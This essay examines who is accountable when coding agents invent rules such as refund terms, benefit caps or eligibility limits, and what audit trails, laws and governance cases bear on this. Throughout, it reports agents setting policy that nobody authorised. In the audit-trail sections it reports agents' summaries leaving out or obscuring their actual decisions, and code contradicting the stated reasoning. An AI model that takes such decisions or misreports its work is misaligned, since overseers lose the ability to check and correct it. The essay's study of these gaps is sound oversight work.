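Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman began testing in 2024 whether language models could turn food stamp and Medicaid policy into code. Their four experiments covered seven states and used GPT-4o, with older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the first experiment. The success rates are now out of date, but the pattern of mistakes is still informative.

- In the first experiment, chatbots did worse when asked for all the eligibility criteria at once than when asked about one at a time.
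- In the second, GPT-4o received the official policy documents. Its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete.
- The third asked it to fill in a template of rules. Without the documents, it got none of the states' income and asset limits right, though it got every citizenship and work requirement right. The documents improved the results.
- The fourth asked for working code. A simple prompt produced unusable code, and a detailed one did best but was still only partly correct.

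The third result makes sense, since citizenship rules vary little between states and financial limits vary a lot. The second result may matter more for current agents, which can usually read whatever documents an agency gives them. An accurate but incomplete summary leaves gaps for the agent to fill when it writes the code, and a reviewer who checks each sentence of the summary against the manual will find no errors.

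Bae studied how to check such code, using the rule for whether a Korean listed company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year. Researchers usually grade a program against answers by someone who has read the same law, so the program and the answers can reflect the same misreading. Bae instead used 10,901 annual disclosures by the companies themselves. Bae's hand-written version of the rule matched 83–86% of the disclosures at first, and 89–90% once it included a transitional provision outside the main text that protected some firms until March 2018.

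Another question was whether those firms could then claim a three-year grace period. Bae thought they could not. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. Code based on either reading would have run without errors. When four AI models wrote the rule, giving them the right provisions seemed to help less when Bae graded the results against the disclosures than against Bae's own reading, though the method partly caused this difference. A benefits agency could likewise compare new code with its caseworkers' past decisions, but it would need to check the disagreements by hand because past practice can also be wrong, as it was in Colorado.

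Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed state agencies are already experimenting with AI in benefits administration, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. This does not establish that a coding agent wrote the system. But if the claim is accurate, no official translated those rules, and the state would have to compare the system's rules with the law afterwards.

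### Who chose the criteria at Veterans Affairs

The best-known federal example is a script for reviewing contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which ProPublica reported on in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, finished the first version on his second day in the job, using AI to help write the code. The script used a language model to classify contracts as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, based on the opening part of each one. It flagged more than 2,000. The model also got some values wrong, listing contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million.

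A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia, who had no background in health care, wrote the main criterion, whether a contract directly supported patient care. The model judged what counted as direct support, one contract at a time. The AI therefore filled gaps in a test a person had written, but it did so while the script was running, not while helping to write the script. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output. It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from the list.

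Notice and comment would probably not have helped here, because the APA exempts matters relating to contracts. The script's criteria could affect veterans' care without the procedure that a change to their benefits might require.

### Would every coding choice need a hearing?

Officials could fairly object that if every choice in code were rulemaking, no benefits system would launch. The French micro-choices strengthen this objection, since even a careful translation contains many. Citron accepts that agencies cannot write a rule for every possible interpretation.

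US law already exempts interpretative rules, which clarify existing law, from notice and comment. A common test for such a rule is whether it leaves officials free to decide otherwise. A caseworker can depart from a guidance memo in an unusual case, but software applies the same interpretation to everyone, so almost every interpretation in code would fail the test and count as binding.

A more workable test is whether the choice follows from the existing rule. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), which Citron cites, the department required eight-foot fences around dangerous animals, but its regulation required only that enclosures be structurally sound. Eight feet may have been a sensible height, but nobody could derive it from that wording any more than seven or nine. The appeals court held that the department needed notice and comment to set the requirement. The $150 cap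 has the same flaw. Coding agents are likely to produce many such figures, because a program that must calculate an amount needs a specific number even where the law gives only a general standard.

For the heating grant, the line might fall as follows.

| What the code does | Example | What the agency probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a stated rule | Uses the income limit in the regulations | Nothing more |
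| Contradicts a stated rule | Refuses tenants, whom the regulations include | Correct the code |
| Interprets a stated rule | Counts firewood as a heating cost | Publish the interpretation, without a comment period |
| Adds a figure the rule does not supply | Caps grants at $150 a month | Remove the cap or put it through notice and comment |

Only the last row needs the slow procedure, so the objection doesn't hold in general. Where the procedure is needed, though, the delay can be serious. In Arkansas, the algorithm returned nearly five months after the ruling. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The department said the ruling had left it with no way to assess anyone. Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, replied that nurses could have gone back to using their judgement, and the dissenting judges saw no evidence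 that the department had asked the federal government whether it could use another method. If the department had given proper notice in 2015, it would probably have avoided the ban.

Finally, Citron suggests that agencies consider not automating any policy, including an interpretation, that has not gone through rulemaking. This would be too strict, because software can hardly avoid interpreting the law. The suggestion makes more sense for invented figures. Instead of holding a public consultation on the cap, the agency could have the software pay ordinary claims and send the family's $210 bill to a caseworker, who would decide whether it was reasonable. The regulation's wording arguably calls for that judgement anyway, and the coding agent removed it when it wrote the cap.

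## What an audit trail must record

The records Colorado gave Citron did not show who came up with the "beggar" question. A company with an invented refund rule could be in the same position within months. It would still have the code, which shows what the rule is, but perhaps no record of who chose it.

### Five questions about the half refund

Suppose the cottage company's cancellation page went live on 1 September, and a consumer authority writes in mid-March to ask why customers got only half their money back. The records needed to answer are in several systems, which keep their data for different periods.

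| Question | Where to look | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the rule come from? | Ticket, prompts, agent's session log | No standard period; depends on each tool and its settings |
| Who knew about it? | Code change, pull request, customer complaints | Code and pull requests normally last as long as the repository |
| Who had authority to set it? | Decision log, pricing policy, minutes | As long as the company keeps them, if they exist |
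| What did anyone check? | Test results, approval | 180 days for the approval's entry in GitHub's online audit log |
| Which customers did it affect? | Release record, bookings, payments | Usually years for payments, because of tax and accounting rules; release records vary |

By mid-March the audit log's entry for the approval has expired. GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* gives the 180-day limit, and only seven days for Git events, such as a developer uploading code. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers keep the log indefinitely unless they set another period, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?* The pull request's page would normally still show the approver's name, but not what that person considered.

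The question about authority is the hardest to answer from technical records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that repository credentials establish only what is technically possible. The developer's account could merge the refund code, but that doesn't mean the developer had the authority to set refund terms. Evidence of that authority would be in a pricing policy or a job description, which no coding tool collects.

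An audit trail must record when tests ran as well as whether they passed. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, proposes checking whether the evidence that a change works is newer than the change. If the agent altered the refund scale after the last test run, the passing results apply to the old rule. Soei's developers found that about one in four sessions that changed code ended without verification, even though a person was present at the end of every session they studied.

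To find the affected customers, the company needs to know which version of the rule calculated each refund. If the booking system stored only the amounts, somebody would have to rerun the old code on six months of cancellations. If it also saved a version number with each refund, a short database search would find them.

### An approval doesn't show that anyone checked

The approval is probably the first record an investigator would request, and Farrag and Saber examined how much such records can prove. In August 2026 they archived 121 items, and they revised their analysis in September. The collection covers the product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the GitHub controls that apply to agents' code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of the nine events between task assignment and deployment, they noted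 what the documents state about five dimensions of accountability:

- authority, or who may act
- execution, or who acted and under which recorded identity
- verification, or who must check and whether anything forces them to
- consequence, or whom the provider's terms make responsible for the output
- record, or what evidence of the event remains

Across nine events and four tools, the documentation named no record showing that users had carried out the checks their contracts require. GitHub's terms for individual users, for example, require them to review, test and validate output before using it. (Three documents for its enterprise customers do not expressly require this, although general law may.) Yet the audit log fields that GitHub lists for a submitted review do not show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or what the reviewer assessed.

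When a GitHub automation changes the details of a ticket, such as who it is assigned to, "every supported action records the reason behind it". The feature does not extend to code, so GitHub does not record a reason when a coding agent halves a refund.

Farrag and Saber first graded checks on a single scale from enforced to advised. One product did not fit that scale, so they asked separately whether work stops until the check happens and whether a person performs it.

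| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check happens | A second developer's approval, if the project requires one | Required automated tests; Cursor's approval of low-risk changes |
| Work can continue without it | Advice to review code before merging | AI reviewers that comment on each change |

Cursor's product was the exception. It rates the risk of each change and can approve those within the customer's limit. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, which is legally consistent because people can remain responsible for work they delegate. But the approval looks the same in the documented record whether a person or the software made the decision. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option for its AI reviewer, which is off unless an administrator enables it. With either product, the half refund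 could reach customers with a recorded approval even though no person had read the change.

Requiring a person to act doesn't guarantee that they read anything. By default, GitHub holds back certain automated workflows on an agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks a button, but that person can click it without looking at the changes. Farrag and Saber found 15 mechanisms that stop work until a check happens. According to the vendors' descriptions, customers can switch on, switch off or potentially bypass 13 of them.

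The study covers what vendors document, not what companies do, and it leaves out OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. Claims that something is undocumented are also difficult to prove. Besides their central finding, Farrag and Saber made eight such claims, and later readings refuted five. Those readings did not refute the central finding, but an overlooked page still could. A second person independently classified the checks and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

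They also argue that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change. This seems too strong, given what a pull request page normally shows. They describe no dispute in which a missing record mattered. Their finding is most useful as a warning not to treat an approval as proof that somebody examined the refund terms.

### What signatures and provenance prove

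Provenance is the record of how a piece of software was made. Much of it relies on digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing the 14 in the refund code to a 15 would change the digest. A digital signature combines a digest with a secret key, so anyone can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact content. Copilot and Cursor sign their agents' commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. A valid signature on the refund code would show that it came from the product and that nobody had altered it since.

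A co-author line is weaker evidence because it is only text in the commit message, and its meaning varies between tools. Farrag and Saber note that Copilot lists the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while Claude Code by default names its model as a co-author in a line that users can remove. They found no standard line for agents in the GitHub and Git documentation they collected.

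Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security framework, offers stronger evidence. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

1. The organisation uses a version control system.
2. The system preserves the history and issues tamper-resistant statements of who changed what, and when.
3. The system enforces the organisation's own technical controls and records that it did so.
4. Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

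At SLSA's top level, the cottage company could prove that two authorised people had agreed to the final version of the page. But SLSA advises only that reviews should cover "at least, security relevant properties of the code", and lets organisations exempt trusted automation from review. Two engineers could look for security holes, find none and satisfy the standard without thinking about refunds. SLSA aims to stop one person from subverting what the organisation intends, but the cottage company had not decided what it intended about the 14 days.

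Another format, in-toto, is for signed statements about something specific, such as a commit. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software releases, propose using it to link a commit to the agent sessions that contributed to it. In their design, a collector outside the agent's control saves a log of each session, including prompts, reasoning and tool use. When somebody commits the code, the collector signs a statement that identifies the commit and lists the digest of every log. Before release, another program checks the signature and digests, and blocks the change if anything is missing.

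An investigator could then start from the commit that introduced the half refund and find the session that produced it. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not prove that the record is complete or that its claims are true. For example, if a developer ran the agent on a laptop that the collector did not cover, that session would be missing from the record.

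Newer formats record authorship in more detail. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link them to the conversation that produced them. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks placed the format in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams that need better traceability (*Agent Trace*, 2026). *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines this kind of attribution with a replayable record of the session.

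An authorship label doesn't reliably show who chose a rule. If the head of sales had dictated the 14-day limit and the agent had typed it, the correct label would be "AI", even though a person chose the rule. If the agent invented the limit and a developer then tidied the function, the label might be "mixed", although the developer never considered the number. Agent Trace has no defined field for who decided or approved a rule, but companies can add their own.

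Two research prototypes try to record why code changed. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) gives each part of the agent's plan an identifier that stays attached to the resulting code, checks and repairs. In an audit of one run, an average of 97.25% of the final records had all their main fields filled in. *TraceCoder* (2026) stores the test failure that prompted each revision. These links would help explain an odd repair, but they are less useful for the half refund, because no test failed and the history would lead back to a plan that the agent wrote itself.

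### Which records the law requires

No general law requires companies to keep a coding agent's prompts or session logs. Several laws require related records, but each has a limited scope.

US securities law covers the cottage company only if it is publicly traded in the United States. The Securities Exchange Act requires such companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and the regulator's rules require it to keep evidence supporting the assessment. Auditors therefore commonly examine how a company approves and tests changes to software that affects its accounts.

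A refund page is such software, and nobody in management authorised the half refund. One small unauthorised rule would not prove that the controls had failed, because the law requires only reasonable assurance. But if the company could show only that a developer had approved the code, it would have weak evidence that management had authorised the payments.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, Mishcon de Reya). The same rule applies to organisations that use the systems (*Article 26*, European Commission). The amended text on EUR-Lex postpones these duties, along with the Act's others for high-risk systems, until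 at least December 2027.

As Kainan and Hershman note, these duties cover the system in operation but not automatically the tool that helped build it. If the online lender's page did count as high-risk AI, its logs might show that it declined the nurse at 10:42 because of a recent move, but they would not show who chose the 12-month limit. The Act's separate duty to prepare technical documentation is more relevant, because Annex IV requires the key design choices and their rationale and assumptions. Providers must keep that documentation for ten years.

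Medicines are subject to stricter rules. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that the agency requires, such as a drug's manufacturing data. Companies must keep secure, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, change or delete those records, and must retain the trails for at least as long as the records themselves. Changes to a record must not obscure the earlier entry. Companies must also keep a dated history of changes to the system's documentation.

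Suppose a drug maker's coding agent decides that a fridge can be too warm for five minutes before the software reports it. The audit trail would show who changed a temperature reading, but it might not show who chose the five-minute limit. That depends on whether the limit appears in the system's documentation.

Part 11 requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Other companies could usefully copy this requirement. A developer who approved the cancellation page could then state that the approval covered the code and not the refund policy.

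| Law | Records about development | Records from the running system |
|---|---|---|
| US financial reporting controls | Evidence that changes to relevant software went through approval and testing | Records of transactions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including design choices | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| FDA Part 11 | Dated history of system documentation | Audit trail of changes to required records |

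### A model record for the half refund

The cottage company could answer most of the consumer authority's questions from one short record, provided someone created it before release. The example below assumes that someone discovered the agent's choice in August and the head of sales accepted it.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Customers who cancel 7 to 13 days before arrival get half their money back | Agent drafts it, head of sales confirms the wording |
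| Request | "Let customers cancel a booking and get their money back"; no amount stated | Ticket |
| Origin | The coding agent chose the days and the amount | Session log, checked by a developer |
| Tool | Product, version and the model that actually ran | Automatic |
| Session | Location and digest of the full log | Automatic |
| Code | File, lines and commit | Automatic |
| Authority | Head of sales, under the company's pricing policy | Company policy |
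| Decision | Accepted on 27 August, because the company seldom relets a cottage at such short notice | Head of sales |
| Check | Cancellations at 14, 13, 7 and 6 days gave the expected refunds on 28 August | Tester who did not request the change |
| Code approval | Approved on 29 August; covers how the code works, not the policy | Developer |
| In force | From 1 September at 09:00; no end date | Release system |
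| Customers | Version 1 of the rule, stored with each refund | Booking system |

Existing tools can fill in many of these fields. Kainan and Hershman's format already has places for the model, logs, tasks and reviewers. It also requires an owner, but that person is the user accountable for the development work, who may not be the rule owner. The company would have to add the decision and the authority for it.

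The "Check" entry follows a principle from nuclear engineering. According to *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), the NQA-1 quality standard requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The paper treats the person who directs the agent as the originator, however much of the code the agent writes. Otherwise, that person could claim to have independently checked code they had requested.

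If the head of sales never saw the rule, the "Decision" field should stay blank. Before release, a blank field could hold back the change. An investigator who found one in March would at least know that nobody with authority had chosen the half refund. A bigger weakness is that somebody has to notice a rule before recording it. The full session log is still needed as a backup, because agents' reports leave out much of what their logs contain.

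### The costs of keeping the evidence

Staff time is likely to cost more than storage. If a company ran 2,000 agent sessions a month and each left five megabytes of text, a year's logs would total 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At 15 minutes each, records for the 160 rules in Alves and colleagues' shopping mall study would take 40 hours. A company could start with rules that set an amount or deny someone something.

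Session logs can also contain passwords, customers' details from a test database and developers' candid remarks. The Soei proposal warns that a secret in a log becomes a security incident, and would filter out sensitive data before it enters the record. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. SLSA allows them to remove material from a project's history for legal or privacy reasons, but only through a documented process. If the company deletes a log but keeps the signed statement about it, an investigator can still see that the log existed and perhaps which model ran, but can't recover the conversation from the log's digest.

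Logs can also hurt a company in court. If the agent noted that most customers will expect a full refund, the note would help a claimant, and the company might prefer not to have it. A company can generally delete records routinely unless it has a specific duty to keep them. But once it reasonably expects a lawsuit in a US federal court, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. Missing records also hurt a company with a good defence, since it can't use them to prove that the head of sales considered the refund terms.

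As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep the short record for as long as customers could sue, which is six years for most contract claims in England, and the raw logs for perhaps a year. It would suspend deletion when a dispute looked likely. This would preserve a record of the decision well beyond GitHub's 180 days without keeping every developer's prompts for six years.

Even a complete log may not explain why the agent chose 14 days. A model's written reasoning shows what it considered, but not necessarily what caused the result. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the code sometimes contradicted the reasoning. In the nuclear software project, AI-written summaries of session logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making", although extra instructions could help preserve important decisions.

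Investigators can rely more on what the agent read, wrote and ran than on its explanation of why it did so. If the log shows that the agent opened an old late-fee calculation with a 14-day limit, the company could run the same ticket several times with and without that file. If the limit appeared only when the file was present, that would be good evidence that the number came from there. The head of sales would still have to provide the business reason for the rule.

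## Who inside the organisation answers for the rule

Even if the "Decision" field in the cottage company's record is blank, somebody at the company has to explain the half refund to customers, change it if it is wrong and perhaps defend it to the board. Company law, accounting rules and financial regulation affect who that should be, although most are older than coding agents.

### Authority over code and authority over policy

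Authority over refunds normally comes from the top of a company. The board of directors oversees the business but usually leaves refund terms to executives, who might decide that refunds should cost no more than 3% of bookings. The head of sales, as the rule owner, works out a refund scale within this limit, and engineers put it into code. People can delegate only authority they hold. The head of sales could let a deputy set refund terms, but a developer could not, because the developer doesn't have that authority.

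The technical permissions somebody gives a coding agent let it change the refund scale as well as the colour of the "Cancel" button, because both are in files. Companies have long relied on programmers to know, without written instructions, which questions belong to another department. When the agent guesses the answer to such a question, it makes the decision at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the head of sales learns of it only if somebody reports it.

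The company authorised a developer to accept code changes, but colleagues take the recorded approval as acceptance of everything in the change, including refund terms, so they don't notice the break in authority. Many companies have a schedule of who may sign contracts and up to what value. They could add that permission to merge code does not include authority to set prices, refunds or eligibility. This would settle any later argument about whether the developer had authority to accept a rule that an agent invented, though it wouldn't stop the agent from inventing one.

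### What directors and officers owe

Delaware law governs directors' duties at many of the largest US companies, because they are incorporated there. Shareholders who believe the directors failed to supervise the company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, but any damages go to the company, and a customer who has lost €200 cannot bring such a suit.

The leading case is Caremark, a 1996 decision about a healthcare company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, sets out its two grounds for liability. Directors can be liable if they failed to put any reporting system in place, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Both grounds require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

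Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) shows what the first ground can look like. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process for receiving food safety reports, according to the court's summary quoted by JD Supra. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal regulations did not show oversight by the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It described a "bottom-line requirement" that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable system, as quoted in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (Jones Day, 2019).

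Officers, the senior executives who run a company, have a similar duty. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) concerned the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and taking part in it. The judge reasoned that officers work at the company full time, while directors meet only a few times a year and depend on officers for information. Officers are therefore better placed to notice warnings, and must deal with them or report them upwards. The duty generally covers an officer's own area, and liability again requires bad faith.

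This ruling may matter more for invented rules than the cases about directors do, because a chief technology officer would probably learn that agents were setting refund terms long before the board heard about it. If credible reports showed that the company was breaking the law, the officer could not safely reply that refunds are the sales department's responsibility.

### Why these claims usually fail

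The McDonald's ruling established a duty but led to no judgment against anybody. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the suit five weeks later. Under the demand futility rule, shareholders must normally ask the board to sue, unless they can show that the directors could not decide impartially. According to Mayer Brown, the court said in dismissing the suit that a failure to act must be "sustained, systematic, or striking" to amount to bad faith. It also rejected the common belief that oversight duties cover only a company's most critical risks.

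A Boeing case shows how much information a board can receive without becoming liable. Shareholders first sued after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the court let the suit proceed because the board had no safety committee and received no regular safety reports. Boeing settled and created both. In January 2024 a door plug came off another Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again, this time arguing that the new reports had been full of warnings.

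In August 2026 the court dismissed the second suit. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) sets out what a claimant must show about a warning, or "red flag":

- It reached the directors.
- It pointed to illegality or serious damage to the company clearly enough that they needed to act.
- They consciously ignored it.
- It was closely connected to the harm that followed.

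The shareholders' 95 pages of alleged red flags did not meet this test. The judge worried that their theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

Courts let some oversight claims proceed. In September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss one in a case involving Teligent (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026). Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports a decision that directors and senior officers could face claims for not responding in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct. Trials are much rarer. A claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Blue Bell trial finished in March 2026, and a win for the directors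 was highly probable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

### Ignored warnings about AI-written rules

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk by May 2026. Shareholders have sued Alphabet's board in a California federal court, alleging that it ignored warnings about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Their allegations concern the data Google used to train its models, not rules that AI wrote.

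Matera, writing about AI that monitors a company for fraud or other problems, argues that AI leaves the legal standard as it was but changes how directors prove good faith. Directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, so they are not liable merely because the system missed something. But if they learn that the system is failing and do nothing, a court might infer conscious disregard. Matera adds that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise.

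The same argument applies to code review. Suppose the online lender is a Delaware company, and its directors hear that reviewers found no invented rules in 20,000 agent-written changes last year. That could mean that the agents invented none, or that reviewers don't recognise such rules. The report alone would not be a red flag, but complaints that contradicted it might be.

Shareholders would have a stronger claim in a case like the following. In January the lender's compliance officer tells the board that agent-written code has declined 3,000 applicants for a reason missing from their letters, in breach of federal credit law. The directors take no action. In April the officer reports 2,000 more cases, and the board again does nothing. A regulator fines the lender in September. The shareholders would have a serious case because the officer had told the directors about the very problem that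 led to the fine, and that it was illegal. A quarterly table that rated "AI-written code" as a high risk would not be enough warning.

Under the second ground, directors are safer when an agent discloses less, because the board then hears less. The first ground limits this problem, at least for a company's central activities. A lender whose board had no way of learning how its software refuses loans would look somewhat like Blue Bell. The cottage company's refund scale is much less comparable to contaminated food, and its directors have little to fear from Caremark whether or not they ask about it.

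### A revenue rule that executives certify

Financial reporting law requires particular executives to sign certain documents. Suppose the cottage company has listed its shares in New York, and its finance team asks a coding agent to "send booking income to the accounts". The agent's code records each payment as revenue on the day it arrives, but under US accounting rules the company should generally wait until the guest stays. If 5,000 customers pay €400 each in December for stays the following summer, that year's revenue is €2 million too high.

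Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report, but not individual lines of code. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls behind the figures and state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses.

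A chief executive who had never heard of the payment-date rule would probably not be criminally liable for a false certification, because that liability requires knowing the certification is false. But the company could still have a material weakness, which is a flaw in its controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement not being caught in time. A material weakness can exist before any figure is wrong. If anyone could merge a revenue rule without an accountant seeing it, the executives would have trouble calling the controls effective, even in a year when the agents guessed correctly.

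Separation of duties is a traditional control that divides work so that no single person can make a mistake, or steal, and also conceal it. In software, this usually means that whoever writes a change cannot also approve and release it. If one session of an agent writes the revenue rule, another tests it, and a third approves it, the log shows three steps, perhaps under three account names. But all three sessions work from a ticket that does not say which date to use, and a model that chose the payment date when writing the code may well accept it when checking.

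Separation can also fail if one developer directs all three sessions, because that developer can then change the company's reported revenue without involving anyone else. Using a different provider's model for the approval might catch more coding errors, but that model would also lack the company's accounting policy unless somebody supplied it. The developer would also still control the process.

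An accountant could catch this error without reading any code by comparing each month's recorded revenue with the nights guests stayed, because the December figures would not match. The head of sales could similarly compare a sample of refunds with the terms customers saw when they booked, but only if the company had stated those terms.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code. No AI was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

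Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and did not then retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after a customer's order had been filled. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched the old function on.

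A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. When staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, Power Peg started there too.

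Knight had received a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that specific problem without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

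The SEC's market access rule required brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders, and their chief executives to certify those controls every year, separately from the Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC found that this wording broke the rule, even though it was an unintentional drafting error. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule.

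The order applies only to Knight, and the rule only to certain brokers, but three of the findings are useful to any company that releases code written by AI agents. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking procedures, not only for the technician's mistake. It expected alerts to go to people who would act on them, and staff to have clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also treated the wording of an executive's certification as important, so a chief executive who certifies that "a review process exists" has not certified that the process works.

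Knight's main remedy, a double-check, works less well for a rule that an agent invented. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented Knight's loss, because a second technician would have known what the eighth server should contain. A second engineer who examines the half refund has nothing to compare it with. Knight's failure was also conspicuous and cost the firm its own money within the hour, whereas a rule that underpays customers could go unnoticed for years while the company profits from it.

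### Regimes that name a responsible person

Banks have more experience than most companies of assigning responsibility for software that makes decisions. In the United States, much of that experience comes from guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they specify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get changes made.

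Ordinary code from a coding agent would rarely count as a "model" under this guidance. A model must be a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The lender's 12-month rule would therefore fall outside the guidance if a bank used it. The coding agent is also outside it, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

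The bank could argue about whether the exclusion applies if the agent had derived the 12-month cut-off from an analysis of past defaults. A statistical theory would then underlie the design, though a single cut-off might still not be "complex". If the agent had simply picked the number, the exclusion would clearly apply. So the guidance is more likely to cover a cut-off based on some evidence than one based on none. That makes sense for a document about statistical models, but it means a bank can't rely on its list of models to find invented rules.

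The Federal Reserve says that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable, although KPMG notes that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management that leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including agentic ones, but had not yet done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

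The UK's rules for financial firms focus on the responsible person rather than the model. Under the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

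In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, used its powers over senior managers to fine Carlos Abarca £81,620. Abarca had been chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that he had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a coding agent's summary without further checks could similarly be asked whether that was enough assurance.

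For a British lender, it would not matter whether the 12-month rule was a model or whether AI had written it. It would be harder to determine which manager was responsible, since one might oversee lending policy and another technology, and each could say the rule was the other's responsibility. Written statements of responsibility help only if the firm has decided beforehand who is responsible for policy that first appears in code.

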